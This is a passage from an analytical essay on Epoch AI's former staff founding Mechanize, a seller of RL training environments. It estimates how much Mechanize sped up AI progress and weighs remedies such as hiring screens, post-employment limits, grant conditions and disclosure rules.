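Epoch's staff learned from FrontierMath how to find problems that the best models can't solve and how to grade the answers. Mechanize needs the same skills. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that the makers of widely used benchmarks were probably the best people to build training tasks. Besiroglu had helped create FrontierMath, and Epoch's clients included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the sort of companies Mechanize sells to.

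Co-founding Epoch also gave Besiroglu a reputation. When Sina (新浪网) reported on the Google deal, it said this background had given him experience in testing AI models.

The Epoch case provides the strongest evidence for this kind of acceleration because it led to a company with paying customers. Dataconomy reported that Mechanize was working with Anthropic and offering salaries of up to $500,000. But the founders might have acquired similar skills elsewhere, and nobody can say how much of the company's success came from Epoch.

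#### A rough estimate of Mechanize's share

Mechanize has not published its revenue, so the estimate below starts from a likely output of 1,500 tasks a year, or about one a week from each of 30 engineers. Barber and Denain report that most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 is rare, and interviewees associated it with especially complex software tasks. Mechanize's tasks cost it $6,000 to $8,000 each in salary alone, so the central estimate assumes that each brings in $15,000, either from one exclusive buyer or from several who each pay less.

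The size of the market is even less certain. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, written from an investor's point of view, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions a year, though growing quickly. The Information reports that one supplier, Fleet, has reached annualised revenue (its latest quarter times four) of more than $60 million, so the total market must be larger than Wing VC's figure for Anthropic suggests. The central case assumes that all buyers spend $1.5 billion a year in total.

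| Case | Income per task | Mechanize's yearly income | All spending on environments | Mechanize's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $8,000 | $12 million | $3 billion | 0.4% |
| Central | $15,000 | $22.5 million | $1.5 billion | 1.5% |
| High | $20,000 | $30 million | $300 million | 10% |

The low case assumes Anthropic spends $1 billion and everyone else spends twice that. In the high case, Fleet alone is a fifth of the market.

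Mechanize's share of spending doesn't measure how much it speeds up AI progress, partly because other suppliers would have met much of the demand without it. If they would have replaced 80% of its output, Mechanize adds 0.3% to the supply of environments in the central case. If AI progress were proportional to that supply, a year's progress would arrive about one day sooner. In the high case, with no replacement, the gain would be about five weeks a year.

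Proportional progress is a generous assumption, because labs spend far more on compute than on environments. But Mechanize's tasks could be worth more than their price. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many simulated websites are too buggy to be useful, so a model may learn more from one carefully built task than from several cheap ones. If Mechanize's tasks were three times as useful per dollar as the average, the central estimate would rise to about three days.

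It is reasonable to assume that others would have replaced most of Mechanize's output. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then a major supplier of training data, at more than $1.4 billion. Surge, another large data company, set up its own group to build environments. Mechanize's rival Mercor also expanded, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Fleet's annualised revenue rose from $1 million late in one year to more than $60 million the next, so a new supplier could grow very fast. But suppliers told Barber and Denain that they struggled to add tasks without losing quality. The estimate doesn't assume complete replacement because a skilled team is hard to replace immediately.

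#### What Google's offer measures

The reported value of the Google deal, more than $1.5 billion, is about 67 times the central estimate of Mechanize's yearly income. That ratio doesn't measure the error in the estimate, because Google was negotiating to hire people and license technology for its own models, while the estimate covers sales of tasks to all labs.

The figure shows what Google might pay to improve its position against its rivals. If catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding a month sooner is worth $1.5 billion to Google, the deal makes sense for Google even if the world's best coding model arrives no earlier. If the engineers would otherwise have built tasks for those rivals, part of Google's gain also comes from the rivals losing that work.

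Google was under unusual pressure at the time. The Next Web reports that Demis Hassabis had stepped back from leading DeepMind and that chief scientist Jeff Dean had left days before the talks became public. Google also could not be sure of keeping the people it hired. Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI co-founder it rehired in 2024, has since left for OpenAI.

To measure a speed-up, an outsider would have to know how Google's models would have developed without the team. Most of the former Mechanize staff work on midtraining, where labs can train a model to imitate successful attempts from RL environments. Their work may well improve Google's models, but an outsider can't tell by how much from the price or their job titles.

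### Research that changes its authors' minds

Researchers can also change their own plans because of what they find. Someone who concludes that AI will develop slowly and that most of its value lies in ordinary jobs may see less danger and a better business opportunity. Barnett explained Mechanize in these terms at its launch, and Sevilla has said that he became more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more.

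It is hard to tell how much Epoch's research caused these views. Barnett had argued against slowing AI for years, so he may have chosen research questions that suited opinions he already held. Studying AI trends can also lead people towards safety work. Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, left to study deception by AI systems.

The effect of a change of mind on AI development cannot simply be added to the effect of staff taking their skills elsewhere. The beliefs of Mechanize's founders gave them a reason to start the company and their skills helped them do it, so both contributed to the same few days of speed-up in the estimate. A change of mind could matter more if it affected the whole institute's choice of research, or if readers became more willing to work for AI developers. There is no evidence for estimating either effect.

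### The same figures in other hands

Epoch's work also helps people trying to prepare for AI or regulate it. An earlier funding page lists a consultation for the British science department and a project for Sentinel Bio on AI models used in biology. Another project, with the energy research institute EPRI, studied how much power AI training needs. The EU AI Office has paid for consultations in 2026.

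Published estimates help government officials more than they help the largest AI developers. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three doesn't much help a company that knows the true number, but it can be the best information an official has. Publication therefore narrows the gap in knowledge between companies and governments. It also helps smaller developers and investors, who lack the true numbers too, so it could still do harm by speeding up AI development.

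There is also no common unit for comparing a few days of acceleration with a better regulation. Someone who thinks governments will use the figures well can accept a larger speed-up than someone who expects governments to do nothing. The available evidence suggests that Epoch itself has sped up AI development only slightly, which makes publication easier to defend.

### The hiring dilemma

After the split, Leong urged organisations to choose their forecasters more carefully while keeping a range of opinions. Yarrow Bouchard thought they could not do both, because screening staff by their views would bias the forecasts, and asked whether there was a third option.

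David Mathers answered that an institute could hire people who expect advanced AI late, or are unsure of the date, but still don't want to speed it up. He belonged to this group, though he thought the risk of extinction might be only around one in a thousand. He accepted that the tension Bouchard described was real, and thought it reasonable for employers and funders to weigh the danger of an echo chamber against that of helping to speed up AI.

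Screening out researchers who would be willing to start an automation company can bias an institute's forecasts, even if it never asks applicants when they expect AI to be able to do most jobs. Suppose ten equally good researchers apply. Six expect this to happen before 2035, and four expect it later. One of the six would be willing to start an automation company, compared with three of the four. If the institute rejects everyone willing to do so, five of the remaining six expect the change before 2035, and the share holding that view rises from 60% to 83%. The one remaining researcher who expects it later is the kind of person Mathers had in mind, but such people are now a small minority of the group.

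The institute could look for more of them. Another participant proposed that it could also screen for motives instead of beliefs, by considering how much applicants want money or how well they understand their own reasons. Leong agreed that "value alignment" was too simple a description of what employers should seek. But motives are hard to judge in an interview, and people can misjudge their own.

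Screening would also have been of limited use here. Barnett's opinions were public, so Epoch didn't need a new test to discover them. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch and helped run it, so he would have helped design any test.

### Other remedies

Restricting where staff may work after leaving would have had more effect. If a one-year restriction had begun around May 2025, when Besiroglu and Erdil planned to leave, they could not have worked for Mechanize until about May 2026. By then the company had raised money at a $500 million valuation, and Fleet's growth shows how quickly the market could expand. The founders would have lost much of their opportunity, although their rivals might have taken it.

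A fair limit on where former staff could work would be expensive. Paying three researchers $400,000 each for the year, roughly what Mechanize offers an engineer, would have cost Epoch $1.2 million, about a seventh of the $8.5 million grant it received in April 2025. Epoch would also have to decide which jobs the limit covered. A ban on working for AI developers would keep former staff out of those companies' safety teams as well, while a narrower ban might not cover the next new kind of company. Researchers who are optimistic about AI would lose the most by accepting such terms, so a limit could bias recruitment much as screening would.

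Grant conditions would have done little to stop Mechanize. A funder can forbid a grantee to spend grant money on making AI more capable, but technology investors funded Mechanize. Conditions could have helped with FrontierMath. If Open Philanthropy had required Epoch to disclose payments from AI companies, Epoch could not have signed a contract that prevented it from naming OpenAI. Shorter grants would let a funder react sooner when an institute changes, but they would probably have made no difference here, because Coefficient Giving continued to support Epoch after the split.

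Epoch could publish selectively, for example by withholding practical advice on RL environments while still publishing the size of training runs. This would deny some help to smaller developers, and regulators would lose little. But departing staff would still take their knowledge with them, and secrecy can make that knowledge more valuable. If Epoch had kept its research on automation private, Mechanize's founders could still have used it, while their critics and competitors could not have read it.

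Requiring researchers to disclose plans to profit from their conclusions would fit this case better. Erdil and Barnett published their essay on broad automation a month before Mechanize launched, and it is not publicly known whether they were already planning the company. If they were, readers had good reason to want to know that when judging the essay. A disclosure rule would put little burden on researchers and wouldn't favour any opinion about AI. It would not have stopped Erdil and Barnett from leaving, but it would have answered some of the complaints about trust.

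Such a rule was still needed after the split. Barber and Denain used Mechanize's estimate of compute spending without mentioning that former Epoch staff had founded the company. The link was widely known by then and the estimate was a minor point, but they could easily have disclosed the link in one sentence.

### Epoch since the split

Epoch has grown since the founders left. It reported that in 2025 it published more than a hundred outputs, more than doubled its reach and raised over $10 million. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has not limited its support to specific projects since the split. In 2026 it has granted Epoch a further $26.1 million, 87% of it for general support.

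The reforms Epoch has announced mostly concern its benchmarks and its relations with clients. Epoch still works for the companies it studies, including Google DeepMind, which now employs Besiroglu.

Epoch AI has not announced any plan to screen applicants by their views on AI risk. It also has no publicly known rule about where employees may work after they leave, so an employee who wanted to start another company like Mechanize could probably do so.
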